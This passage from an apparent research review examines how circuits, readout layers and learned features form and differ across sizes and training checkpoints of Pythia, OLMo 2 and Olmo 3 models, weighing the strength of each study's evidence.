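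- **Same algorithm:** the types of head pass information to one another in the same order. The team tested this at several sizes only for indirect objects. For greater-than they did a brief check that the expected components were present, and for the other two tasks they confirmed mainly that MLPs dominate.

Repeated runs also give some support to the "same type of head" finding. Trott found that heads attending to the preceding token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of Pythia-14M, although they did not always settle in the same layer. Tigges and colleagues had only one run per size, but researchers could now repeat the indirect-object analysis on ten runs each at 160M and 410M. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) already used all ten runs at each of the five smallest sizes, but it studied word probabilities,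 not circuits.

The finding that larger models have larger circuits needs more caution. Tigges and colleagues averaged each circuit's number of components over all checkpoints and correlated the averages with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect objects and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six model sizes, from 70M to 2.8B, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and only the one for greater-than does. The averages also seem to include early checkpoints, where the models could not yet do the tasks and, according to the team, the circuits mean little.

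They interpret the trend as diffusion, in which a larger model spreads the same role over more heads rather than making each head more specialized. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) offers some support for this. It identifies a specialized function for 27 of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M (18.8 per cent) and 65 of the 384 in Pythia-410M (16.9 per cent), so the count more than doubles while the share changes little. The design partly guarantees the similar shares, though, because the researchers examined only the top 30 heads in the smaller model and the top 80 in the larger, 21 per cent in each case. A cutoff taken from the data also gave similar shares, 16.0 and 18.2 per cent.

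Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. They studied four tasks that small models can do, which leaves little room for models of different sizes to solve them differently, and they think the results may well differ on harder tasks. All the models also come from one family, and Venkatesh's comparison with Qwen suggests that another family's circuits could look different.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

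*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from a team at the Technical University of Darmstadt, raised a more basic problem. If a search returns different circuits from the same model on the same task, a difference between two models' circuits may be weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

The team used a copying task that involves no meaning. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should produce the sixth. They sorted words by how often they occur in the Pile and built a dataset from each of four frequency bands, plus a control set of mixed words. They repeated the procedure three times for each dataset and each of five Pythia sizes, which gave 75 circuits. They searched for the circuits with ACDC, an older and slower method that patches each edge in turn and removes it if the output barely changes.

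In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Accuracy is how often the circuit alone produces the right word. Each edge count is the average share of edges in the circuit multiplied by the total number of edges in the model's graph.

| Model | Edges in circuit (approx.) | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rarer-word circuit tested on commoner words | Commoner-word circuit tested on rarer words |
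|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 410 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| 160M | 1,410 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| 410M | 3,550 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 1B | 910 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| 1.4B | 2,260 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Two circuits from the same band differed almost as much as two circuits from different bands. At 1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges turned up in all three extractions from a band, yet circuits from one extraction worked just as well on another's test data. Adding the edges unique to one band's circuit to the edges that all bands shared raised accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the band the edges came from. The team calls this pattern, in which circuits look different but do the same thing, phantom specialization.

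The last two columns are the strongest evidence against full interchangeability. At 1.4B, circuits transferred from more common words to rarer ones scored 20 points lower than circuits transferred the other way. The team attributes the gap to circuit size, since the circuits from rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits from more common words. Consistent with this, the gap did not appear in a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, where the circuits from rarer words were not systematically larger.

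A search that could not detect differences would also have found none, so the team tested their procedure on small transformers trained to follow two rules that were shown to use different components. The procedure detected the difference in all six models. It could still miss small effects, and it did not look for specialization at particular word positions or in features inside a component.

The edge counts follow the models' layout more than their parameter counts. The 1B circuit is smaller than the 160M one, probably because the 1B model has only 128 heads. The comparison is rough, since the team set a separate pruning threshold for each size, but it shows that a finding like "larger models have larger circuits" can depend on which sizes and which method a researcher uses.

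The Darmstadt team also criticizes Tigges and colleagues for comparing circuits at the level of heads. A test at that level keeps every connection leaving a selected component, including connections that the search rejected. On the copying task, keeping these connections raised the accuracy of the shared edges by 22 points at 70M and 85 points at 1.4B, so a head-level test can make circuits in larger models look much more complete than they are. The criticism applies to Tigges and colleagues' comparisons of components across checkpoints, but less to their circuit search, because there they corrupted every edge outside the circuit.

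EAP-IG also did badly in the new study. At the circuit sizes that ACDC chose, its circuits produced the right word only 15 per cent of the time at 160M and 2 per cent at 1.4B. These figures don't apply directly to the earlier work, because the Darmstadt test requires the right word to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, while the indirect-object score only compares "Mary" with "John". The Darmstadt team says that EAP-IG's usual selection of top-ranked edges can leave disconnected pieces. Tigges and colleagues instead built their circuits greedily, which Hanna and colleagues had found more faithful.

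Some of the component turnover that Tigges and colleagues saw between checkpoints may therefore be noise from the search. They found that larger models had more stable circuits over training, while the Darmstadt team found that repeated searches agreed less in larger models. Both results can be true, because the first concerns components and the second concerns individual edges, and a larger model has many more edges to choose between. The evidence that head 6 in layer 4 changed is more reliable, because its name-mover score doesn't depend on a circuit search. The score is computed from the head's own weights, by checking whether they turn a name in the input into a high score for that name in the output.

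### Shared syntax in Pythia and Gemma 3

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tested whether a model handles related grammatical constructions with the same parts. They patched layers, MLPs and heads directly, which avoided the problem of choosing edges. They used Pythia at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and Google's Gemma 3 at 1B and 12B, with 200 test examples per construction.

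Seven constructions involve a filler and a gap. The sentence can end after "The man knows who the teacher liked", because "who" fills the place of the missing object, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her". The other eight involve words like "any" that need a suitable context. For example, "any" can follow "Only the boys have" but not "Even the boys have".

For filler-gap sentences, Pythia-1B relied on the same few heads in every construction, chiefly heads 5 and 6 of layer 7 and head 2 of layer 9. These heads carry information about the filler to the verb at the end. The model used the same heads for twenty natural sentences with embedded questions as for the artificial sentences. For "any", the important components varied with the construction.

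Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy rose or held on nearly all the filler-gap patterns and improved noticeably in other categories, such as quantifiers and words like "any". In subject-verb agreement, all the gains came from sentences where a distracting phrase or clause separates the subject from its verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track sentence structure in general, not only fillers and gaps.

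The shared filler-gap mechanism appeared at every size in both families. It was in earlier layers in models with more layers. The 2.8B and 6.9B models gave similar results, so a larger hidden size alone seems to change little. These results are evidence that models of different sizes have the same kind of localized mechanism. They support the claim that the models share a type of head more than the claim that they share an algorithm, because Kumon and Yanaka did not trace the connections between components at each size.

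They also compared six checkpoints of the 1B model. Scores for embedded questions were close to their final values by step 4,000, while those for a rarer construction ("Who the dancer is listening to is …") still lagged at step 10,000. Embedded questions were about 15 times as common as this construction in a sample of English text.

Most of the detail comes from Pythia-1B, which differs from the rest of the suite in its number format and its large heads. One of its released checkpoints also has a defect, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*. Kumon and Yanaka ran each experiment once and only in English. The agreement between 2.8B and 6.9B is better evidence about the effect of size, and the Gemma results are better evidence that the mechanism isn't peculiar to Pythia.

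## Finding when a mechanism forms during training

Tigges and colleagues placed the emergence of name-mover heads in Pythia between 2 and 8 billion tokens of training. Such dates depend on how researchers detect the mechanism. Most use the model's outputs, which depend on both the hidden state (here, the vector at the last token after the final layer) and the readout. Training changes both at once, and He and colleagues looked for ways to separate their effects.

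### Two sources of a changing logit

Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in the readout. A token's logit is the dot product of its row, *w*, with the hidden state, *h*. If training changes them by Δ*h* and Δ*w*, the new logit is (*h* + Δ*h*) · (*w* + Δ*w*). Subtracting the old logit leaves

Δlogit = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

The change in a logit during training gives only the sum of three terms. Changing the hidden state alone contributes Δ*h* · *w*, changing the readout alone contributes *h* · Δ*w*, and Δ*h* · Δ*w* appears only when both change.

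A change in the readout alone can change a model's answer, as in this made-up example. Suppose the hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" is (1, 2), where the 2 encodes a plural subject. At step 1,000, the readout row for "are" is (1, 0) and the row for "is" is (1.5, 0). The logits are 1 and 1.5, so the model picks "is". By the end of training, the rows have become (1, 1) and (1.5, −1). The same hidden state now gives logits of 3 for "are" and −0.5 for "is", so the model picks "are".

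Pythia-1B does something similar on this sentence, which is one of 320 prompts that combine 20 nouns, in singular and plural form, with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". At step 1,000, the model's own readout favours the right verb on 80 per cent of the prompts, and this sentence is one of the 64 failures. When He and colleagues decoded the same hidden states with the readout from the final checkpoint, accuracy rose to 92.5 per cent.

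That gain is hard to interpret. Rotating every hidden state and readout row in the same way leaves all the logits unchanged, so two checkpoints may encode the same information in different coordinates. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent, not far above chance. The gain therefore depends on the orientation of the final readout as a whole, not on a better arrangement of the words relative to one another. The cabinet sentence illustrates the ambiguity well, but it is weak evidence that the readout was limiting the model.

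### Probes and readout swaps

He and colleagues used two diagnostics to separate the hidden state from the readout. A linear probe shows whether the hidden state contains information such as the subject's number. A readout swap keeps the hidden state fixed and decodes it with another checkpoint's readout. They tried many intermediate readouts, excluding the final one, and kept the best. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with 50 as chance.

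| Model | Example prompt | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | The keys to the cabinet | 45 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| 1B | The judge by the street | 53 | 98 | 48 | 48 | 93 |
| 6.9B | The keys to the cabinet | 60 | 93 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| 6.9B | The judge by the street | 43 | 95 | 49 | 48 | 90 |
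| 6.9B | Katherine can't help (herself) | 60 | 63 | 48 | 48 | 90 |

At step 512, the probe identified the subject's number almost every time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. The outputs had begun to improve by step 1,000, but Pythia has no checkpoint between these steps, so the length of the lag is unknown. But for reflexives such as "herself", the probe and the outputs improved together.

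In the swap results, none of the intermediate readouts could extract the subject's number from the step-512 state, so the hidden state probably also had to change before the model could answer. The table is good evidence that the information is present before the model uses it, but it does not show that a slow readout caused the delay.

Next-token prediction gives clearer evidence of a lagging readout. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, swapping in the readout from step 1,000 lowered Pythia-1B's loss on hidden states from step 256 by 1.50 nats, which makes the right token about 4.5 times as probable on a typical prediction. But only 2.3 per cent of the test tokens were English. The best swap lowered the loss on English by only 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73 nats. On the English tasks that most Pythia studies use, the readout may therefore lag much less than on the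 multilingual text.

Some gaps between the probe's accuracy and the model's remain at the end of training. On prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", the probe on the finished 6.9B model is right every time, while the model's readout gives the right verb a higher score than the wrong one only 75 per cent of the time.

### When the readout reorganizes

To track the readout itself, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its weights at 32 checkpoints. It approximates the row of token *v* at checkpoint *t* as

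row(*v*, *t*) ≈ *b*(*t*) + *z*₁(*v*)*d*₁(*t*) + *z*₂(*v*)*d*₂(*t*) + …

Each token's coefficients *z* stay fixed throughout training, while the directions *d* can change at every checkpoint. Latent 5 is therefore the same latent at every checkpoint, and the length of *d*₅(*t*) measures how strongly it affects its tokens' logits at step *t*. A latent counts as active for a token only at checkpoints where its contribution exceeds a threshold, so it can appear or fade during training. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint would number their latents differently, and matching them afterwards is error-prone. The method needs only the saved weights, not text.

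The team then measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including changes in the lengths of the directions and how far they rotated, and combined them into a score that is high only where several changes coincide. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. The team compared this peak with scores from shifting each of the six measures in time independently. The p-value was 0.005 at the two smaller sizes and 0.04 at 6.9B.

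They ran the same test on OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with a different architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. Its score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, 1 to 3 per cent of the way through its main pretraining stage, but the p-value was 0.12, so the window has not yet been confirmed outside Pythia.

The agreement between Pythia's sizes is also less precise than it looks. Each candidate window starts at a saved checkpoint and covers a roughly threefold range of steps. The neighbouring candidates start at steps 256 and 1,000, so models that reorganized at somewhat different times could easily receive the same window. When the team resampled the latents, the 6.9B model kept its window in only 222 of 400 trials.

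The share of crosscoder latents that persist through training rises with model size, from 7 per cent at 160M to 64 per cent at 1B and 98 per cent at 6.9B. This trend may have little to do with the models, because changing the dictionary's settings at 160M moves the share from under 1 per cent to 83 per cent. The window is much more robust, since 20 of the 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia gave the same one.

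Word meanings become decodable from the readout at about the same time. He and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-160M's readout rows to recognize 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from the lexical database WordNet. All 35 became decodable by step 1,000, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000.

### Four training runs of 31 million parameters

Pythia's learning-rate warmup ends at step 1,430, while the mechanism is forming and every other part of the model is also changing. We can see from saved checkpoints that these events coincide, but not which of them determines when the mechanism forms. He et al. therefore trained four models of 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the same order and from the same starting weights. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate. The fourth kept the normal rate and halved the warmup.

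| Readout learning rate | Warmup (steps) | Median step at which latents peak | Step of fastest change | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 1,430 | 128 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| 1× | 1,430 | 64 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| 1× | 715 | 64 | 1,024 | 3.35 |
| 4× | 1,430 | 32 | 512 | 3.37 |

A faster readout developed earlier, but a shorter warmup did not change these two dates. The probe's early lead over the outputs was also shorter with a faster readout, ending by step 1,024 in three runs and by step 2,048 in the slowest. In the slowest run, applying the step-512 readout to step-256 hidden states cut the loss by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after rotation. In the 4× run, each checkpoint's own readout worked best.

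Only the readout's learning rate differed between the three runs, so it must have caused the shift. No released checkpoint could have shown this. But the intervention also changed the hidden states, because a model's layers learn from gradients that pass through its readout. He and colleagues trained one model per condition, and the readout held about 42 per cent of the parameters, compared with 10 per cent in Pythia-1B. Their probe predicted how common the next word was, not a grammatical feature such as subject number.

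The result matters for comparing model sizes because Pythia's larger models generally train at lower learning rates. When dates based on model outputs differ between sizes, part of the difference could come from how fast the readouts learn. The 31M runs don't measure that effect directly, since they changed the readout's learning rate relative to the rest of the model.

### Following latents through the hidden states

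Activation crosscoders apply the same idea to the model's activations on text. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) fitted them to the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about 1 billion parameters. For Pythia, they chose checkpoints at about 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, plus the end of training. Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance at about 128 million tokens to above 90 per cent at about 4 billion.

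A latent has a separate direction for each checkpoint, and its relative length shows when it exists. For two checkpoints,

relative length = |*d* at the later checkpoint| / (|*d* at the earlier| + |*d* at the later|)

A value near 0 means the latent has faded, a value near 1 means it is new, and 0.5 means that both checkpoints use it equally. Bayazit and colleagues added a version that replaces the lengths with the latent's estimated effect on the task. They estimate how much deleting the latent would lower the right answer's log-probability relative to the wrong one's, and divide the absolute value by the sum over all the checkpoints. Four latents from Pythia-1B show different histories:

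| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Latents for grammatical classes mostly replaced latents for particular word pieces. The change continued after accuracy had levelled off at 4 billion tokens, so a benchmark would not have shown it. In BLOOM, a multilingual family, latents for single languages merged into shared ones. This happened more for languages in Latin script than for Hindi or Arabic.

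He and colleagues' work exposes a weakness in the effect-based measure, which uses output probabilities that pass through each checkpoint's own readout. The 1-billion and 4-billion checkpoints fall at about steps 512 and 2,000, before and after the readout reorganizes. A latent could seem to form between them only because the readout had started to use it. Relative length avoids this problem but doesn't show whether the latent matters for the task. Both measures also depend on which checkpoints share the dictionary. In the readout study, 24 per cent of Pythia-1B's latents were early and then decayed, but almost none did when the team left out the checkpoints before step 256.

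Ge and colleagues (2026) also fitted crosscoders to activations across checkpoints. He and colleagues, who borrowed their method for switching latents off, report that Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens of text, twice as many as Bayazit and colleagues, and that Ge's dictionaries for Pythia-160M had roughly 47 to 64 latents active at a time. These figures and the three 1-billion-parameter models don't show how a latent's history changes with model size. Compute is one obstacle to finding out. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a three-checkpoint crosscoder takes 12 GPU-hours at 1 billion parameters, and they expect difficulties beyond 7 billion.

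### Phases in word prediction

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* studies word predictions in more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It compares each model's word probabilities with n-gram probabilities counted in the model's own training text. A unigram probability is a word's frequency, a bigram probability depends on the previous word, and a 5-gram probability depends on the previous four words.

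At every size, the models' predictions matched unigrams best at first, then bigrams, then longer sequences. Larger models later moved further away from the short n-grams. This offers another explanation for the cabinet sentence, because a model that relied on bigrams would predict the next word from "cabinet" alone and probably choose "is".

To see whether the order depends on the transformer design, the researchers trained 18 more models, using six seeds for each of Pythia's architecture and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. All three architectures received the same text in the same sequence. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93.

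These phases describe average behaviour over tens of thousands of words. Word frequency alone can produce much of the correlation. Models with nearly the same average can still differ on particular sentences, as van der Wal and colleagues found for Pythia's seeds. The phases also come from model outputs, so their timing includes any delay the readout adds.

### Word senses in Pythia-14M and 410M

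In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used a measure other than the readout to find when a mechanism formed. They took pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", measured the distance between the model's two vectors for "lamb", and calculated how much of the variation in human judgements of relatedness this distance explained. It explained 15 per cent in the finished 14M model, 52 per cent in the 410M model and 60 per cent in the 6.9B model, the best.

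Performance changed sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000. By step 2,000 the 14M model was close to its final score, while larger models kept improving. The hidden states therefore changed abruptly at about the same time as the readout, and a lagging readout can't explain this result.

Rivière and Trott next looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to "marinated". In the 14M model, two heads in layer 3 did this more as performance rose. They then changed the sentences to test how general this behavior was. With "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 attended mainly to the word just before "lamb". When a verb determined the meaning, as in "He swung the bat", mostly different heads attended to it. The 410M model had several heads that attended to the informative word in all these conditions.

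Disabling the heads showed the opposite pattern. In the 14M model, it removed about a fifth more of the original score than disabling control heads in the same layer. In the 410M model, disabling six heads had a tiny effect on average and none in the model's best layer. The 410M model has 384 heads and the 14M model has 24, so other heads in the larger model may do the same work as the disabled ones. In the 14M model, disabling head 1 lowered the score most early in training and disabling head 2 lowered it most later, much like the turnover of heads in the 160M model's indirect-object circuit.

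Rivière and Trott repeated the developmental analysis on nine seeds of the 14M model. Attention to the informative word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest. They did not repeat the analysis on the 410M seeds. The timing is therefore well supported at 14M, but the claim that a larger model develops more general heads depends on a single run.

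### Choosing checkpoints, seeds and controls

Checkpoints should be frequent when the model is changing fast, which in these studies is the first few thousand steps. Pythia has only two checkpoints in the window when the readout forms, at steps 512 and 1,000. A new suite could save several per doubling of the step count until about step 10,000. Extra runs at small sizes are practical, since each 31M run took about 21 hours on one GPU.

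Uneven checkpoint spacing also distorts comparisons, because more can change over a longer gap. In the 31M runs, a late burst of rotation in the readout came from the longest interval between checkpoints. He and colleagues corrected for this in Pythia by measuring change per unit of log-step.

A sudden jump at one checkpoint may come from a fault in that checkpoint. Applying Pythia-1B's readout from step 116,000 to hidden states from step 47,000 more than doubles the loss, but with the next readout tested, the loss falls most of the way back. Checking neighbouring checkpoints and, where they exist, other seeds would catch most such cases.

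Repeated seeds are most useful when researchers record when a function forms separately from where it forms, because in the 14M results the timing is consistent across seeds but the location varies. Pythia has no repeated seeds above 410M, so a difference of one checkpoint between two sizes in that range is too small to interpret.

A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline from step 0. On the indirect-object task, a probe on Pythia-6.9B was already 93 per cent accurate before any training, probably because an untrained network still preserves word order. He et al. also trained probes on the prompt's words alone, on random numbers and on shuffled labels, to rule out surface cues and overfitting. Variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", must be kept together in either the training or the test data. When they could be separated, all 35 WordNet categories seemed decodable in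 Pythia-160M. When they were kept together, one category, nouns for relations, stayed at chance throughout training.

The choice of score can also change when an ability appears to form. On the relative-clause prompts, the finished 6.9B model ranks the right verb above the wrong one 75 per cent of the time but never ranks it first in the whole vocabulary, so by the stricter score the model never acquires the ability.

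## OLMo and other fully open families

Many mechanisms cannot be studied in the Pythia models because the models are not capable enough. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offers a stronger alternative in its OLMo models, which are fully open. Ai2 releases their training text, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 answers about 90 per cent of the harder ARC science questions correctly when given five worked examples, while Pythia-12B answered about 30 per cent correctly without examples.

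*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes four sizes of OLMo 2, with 7B, 13B and 32B as the targets and 1B as a size for experiments. All four share a tokenizer, a basic layer design and a pretraining mix of 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text. After pretraining, each model goes through mid-training, a short stage on selected web pages, academic papers, instruction data and synthetic mathematics, during which the learning rate falls to zero.

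### How far OLMo 2 is a controlled suite

| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens (trillions) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Passes through the text mix | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Pretraining tokens per parameter (approx.) | 2,700 | 560 | 385 | 190 |
| Layers | 16 | 32 | 40 | 64 |
| Hidden size | 2,048 | 4,096 | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Attention heads per layer | 16 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
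| Key-value sets per layer | 16 | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| Sequences per step | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Peak learning rate (×10⁻⁴) | 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Mid-training runs | 3 of 50B tokens | 3 of 50B tokens | 3 of 100B, 1 of 300B | 3 of 100B, 1 of 300B |
| Released model | One of the three runs | Average of three | Average of four | Average of four |

Tokens per parameter are calculated from the models' nominal sizes, except for the "1B" model, which has 1.5 billion parameters according to Ai2's Nathan Lambert in *OLMo 2 1B training lessons*. The ratio varies about 14-fold across the OLMo 2 family, compared with 170-fold in Pythia. Even so, the smallest OLMo 2 model was trained on about as many tokens per parameter as Pythia's smallest models, whose accuracy fell late in training.

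The sizes do not share a training recipe in Pythia's sense, and they may not share a data order. Ai2 presents the text mix, not its order, as the common element. Even if the order were the same, the batches would differ because the batch size changes. The 13B and 32B models also train on part of the text a second time, starting near step 465,000. Researchers therefore have to use each size's training configuration to work out which text a model was trained on before a given checkpoint.

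All sequences have 4,096 tokens, so step 1,000 falls at 2.1 billion tokens in the 1B model, 4.2 billion in the 7B and 8.4 billion in the two largest. The batch-size effect that Aoyama and colleagues found, rather than model size, could cause the 13B model to need more tokens than the 1B to form induction heads. Learning-rate warmup lasts 2,000 steps at every size, so it also ends at different token counts.

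The learning rate doesn't follow model size. Walsh and colleagues tested peak rates from 3 to 12 × 10⁻⁴ on the 7B model. Higher rates gave lower loss early in training, but lower rates gave lower loss later, with 3 × 10⁻⁴ overtaking 6 × 10⁻⁴ well after 200 billion tokens. When the team reduced each rate to zero over 50 or 100 billion tokens, the differences in loss nearly vanished. The choice of learning rate should therefore have little effect on comparisons of finished OLMo 2 models, but it can affect comparisons of checkpoints from the middle of training.

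The 32B model is also the only one to use grouped-query attention, which Venkatesh suspects concentrates the indirect-object circuit in fewer heads. If that circuit looked simpler in OLMo 2 32B than in the 13B, size would be only one possible explanation. Ai2 also trained the 32B with a new codebase and, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), switched PyTorch versions mid-run to gain speed. The switch slightly changed the computation of one term in the training objective.

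The 1B and 7B models are the cleanest pair for comparison across scale. They share an attention design, a learning-rate schedule and a mid-training budget of 50 billion tokens, and they were pretrained on nearly equal numbers of tokens. They still differ in batch size, peak learning rate, depth and hidden size.

### The released model is not the last checkpoint

Let *w* be the 7B model's weights at the end of pretraining. Three mid-training runs start from *w* and process the same text in different orders, which moves the weights by Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃. Ai2 releases the average:

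released model = *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃) / 3

The checkpoint series splits into three branches after pretraining. No training run reached the released weights, which lie between the end points of these branches. At 13B and 32B there are four branches, and the mixture for the 300-billion-token branch is 10.8 per cent mathematics, compared with 17.5 per cent for the other three.

This affects claims about development. Suppose a name-mover head appears in the released 7B model but is weak in the last checkpoint of one branch. The head may have formed in another branch, or averaging may have strengthened it. A researcher can check, because the README of Ai2's *OLMo* code repository lists the final checkpoint of every branch for 1B, 7B and 13B. This issue doesn't arise for the 1B model, because Ai2 ran three branches but released the end point of only one. The unused branches can serve as replicates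 that differ only in the order of the mid-training text.

Averaging usually helps benchmark scores a little. Walsh and colleagues tried six mid-training mixes on the 7B model, and the average of three runs beat the best single run by 0.3 to 2.0 points on multiple-choice tasks. They describe the average as consistently equal or better, but with one mix it solved 43.0 per cent of 200 school mathematics problems, while the best single run solved 60.5 per cent. Averaging can therefore weaken an ability that individual runs have.

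Mid-training can also change how much ability varies with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1B model rose from 3.3 to 43.8 per cent during mid-training and the 32B from 56.2 to 78.8, which narrowed the gap from 53 points to 35. In a smaller experiment, the 7B model trained on 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics, and its accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems rose from 28.5 to 63.5 per cent. That is as much text as the model processes in about 140 pretraining steps, so a series with one checkpoint every thousand steps would probably miss the change. The text included GSM8K's training problems and copies with changed numbers, so the model may have learned mostly how to present calculations it could already do.

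According to the repository's README, checkpoints are available at least every 1,000 steps. That is too sparse to capture the earliest mechanisms. Name-mover heads, for example, would appear before step 1,000 in the 13B OLMo 2 if they formed after as few tokens as in Pythia. Ai2 later reran the start of the 1B model's training and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. The rerun starts from the same weights as the original but is not identical to it, according to the model card for *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. The card lists only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 as present in both sets, which suggests that the original series on Hugging Face is sparser than the README describes.

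### Post-training, and Olmo 3

OLMo 2 extends past pretraining, where Pythia stops. The Ai2's *OLMo 2* collection on Hugging Face contains models saved after each of three post-training stages:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers;
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers;
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

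These stages vary with size too. The 7B and 13B models learned from 939,104 example prompts and the 1B and 32B models from 866,138, after extra filtering. For RLVR, Ai2 used the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO at 7B and 13B and GRPO at 32B. Scores on a safety test fell by less than a point during that stage at 7B and 13B, but from 91.9 to 85.9 at 32B. The larger drop may not be due to size alone, because the data and algorithm also changed.

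Olmo 3, released in late 2025, has two sizes, 7B and 32B. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, divide the training of the base model into three stages:

1. Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The 32B model used about 5.5 trillion, or roughly 170 per parameter.
2. Mid-training on 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction data, with some worked reasoning.
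3. A long-context extension of 50 billion tokens at 7B and 100 billion at 32B, which raises the length of text the model can handle to about 65,000 tokens.

The team releases intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model of each stage. It merged models here too, averaging two parallel mid-training runs of the 32B, so the start of the long-context stage probably doesn't match the end of either run.

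Post-training then produces a Think model that reasons at length before it answers, an Instruct model that answers directly, and RL-Zero, which is trained with reinforcement learning straight from the 7B base model. Ai2 has since extended the reinforcement learning at the 32B size and released the results as Olmo 3.1.

RL-Zero helps test whether a mechanism came from reinforcement learning, because it applies reinforcement learning to the base model without first fine-tuning it on example answers. But the base model was already trained on instructions and reasoning during mid-training, so a researcher who wants a model trained only on ordinary text would need the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. Olmo 3 comes in only two sizes, 7B and 32B, so comparing them can reveal a difference but not a trend across scale.

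### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used several of these checkpoint series to test whether models acquire skills in the same order. They studied nine models: OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B and 13B, Olmo 3 7B, Pythia at 410M, 1.4B and 12B, and two 7B models from the LLM360 project, Amber and Crystal. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

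Liu and colleagues counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold. They then ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying emerged first, followed by simple string operations, extracting facts from a passage, logic, world knowledge and multistep arithmetic. Composite tasks most often emerged after their parts.

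The agreement disappeared when Liu and colleagues instead dated a skill by when a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. A fixed threshold partly measures difficulty, because any model takes longer to reach 80 per cent on hard tasks. Skills that never emerged also tied for last place in the ranking. The result is stronger evidence for a common order of difficulty than for a common order in which mechanisms form.

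The sampling is also coarse, with about 20 checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of each run. For a run of that length, this is one checkpoint per 50 billion tokens, although the paper reports a spacing of about 20 billion. In Pythia, induction heads, name movers and the reorganization of the readout all appear before 20 billion tokens. The paper also reports 45 pairs of models, but nine models make only 36.

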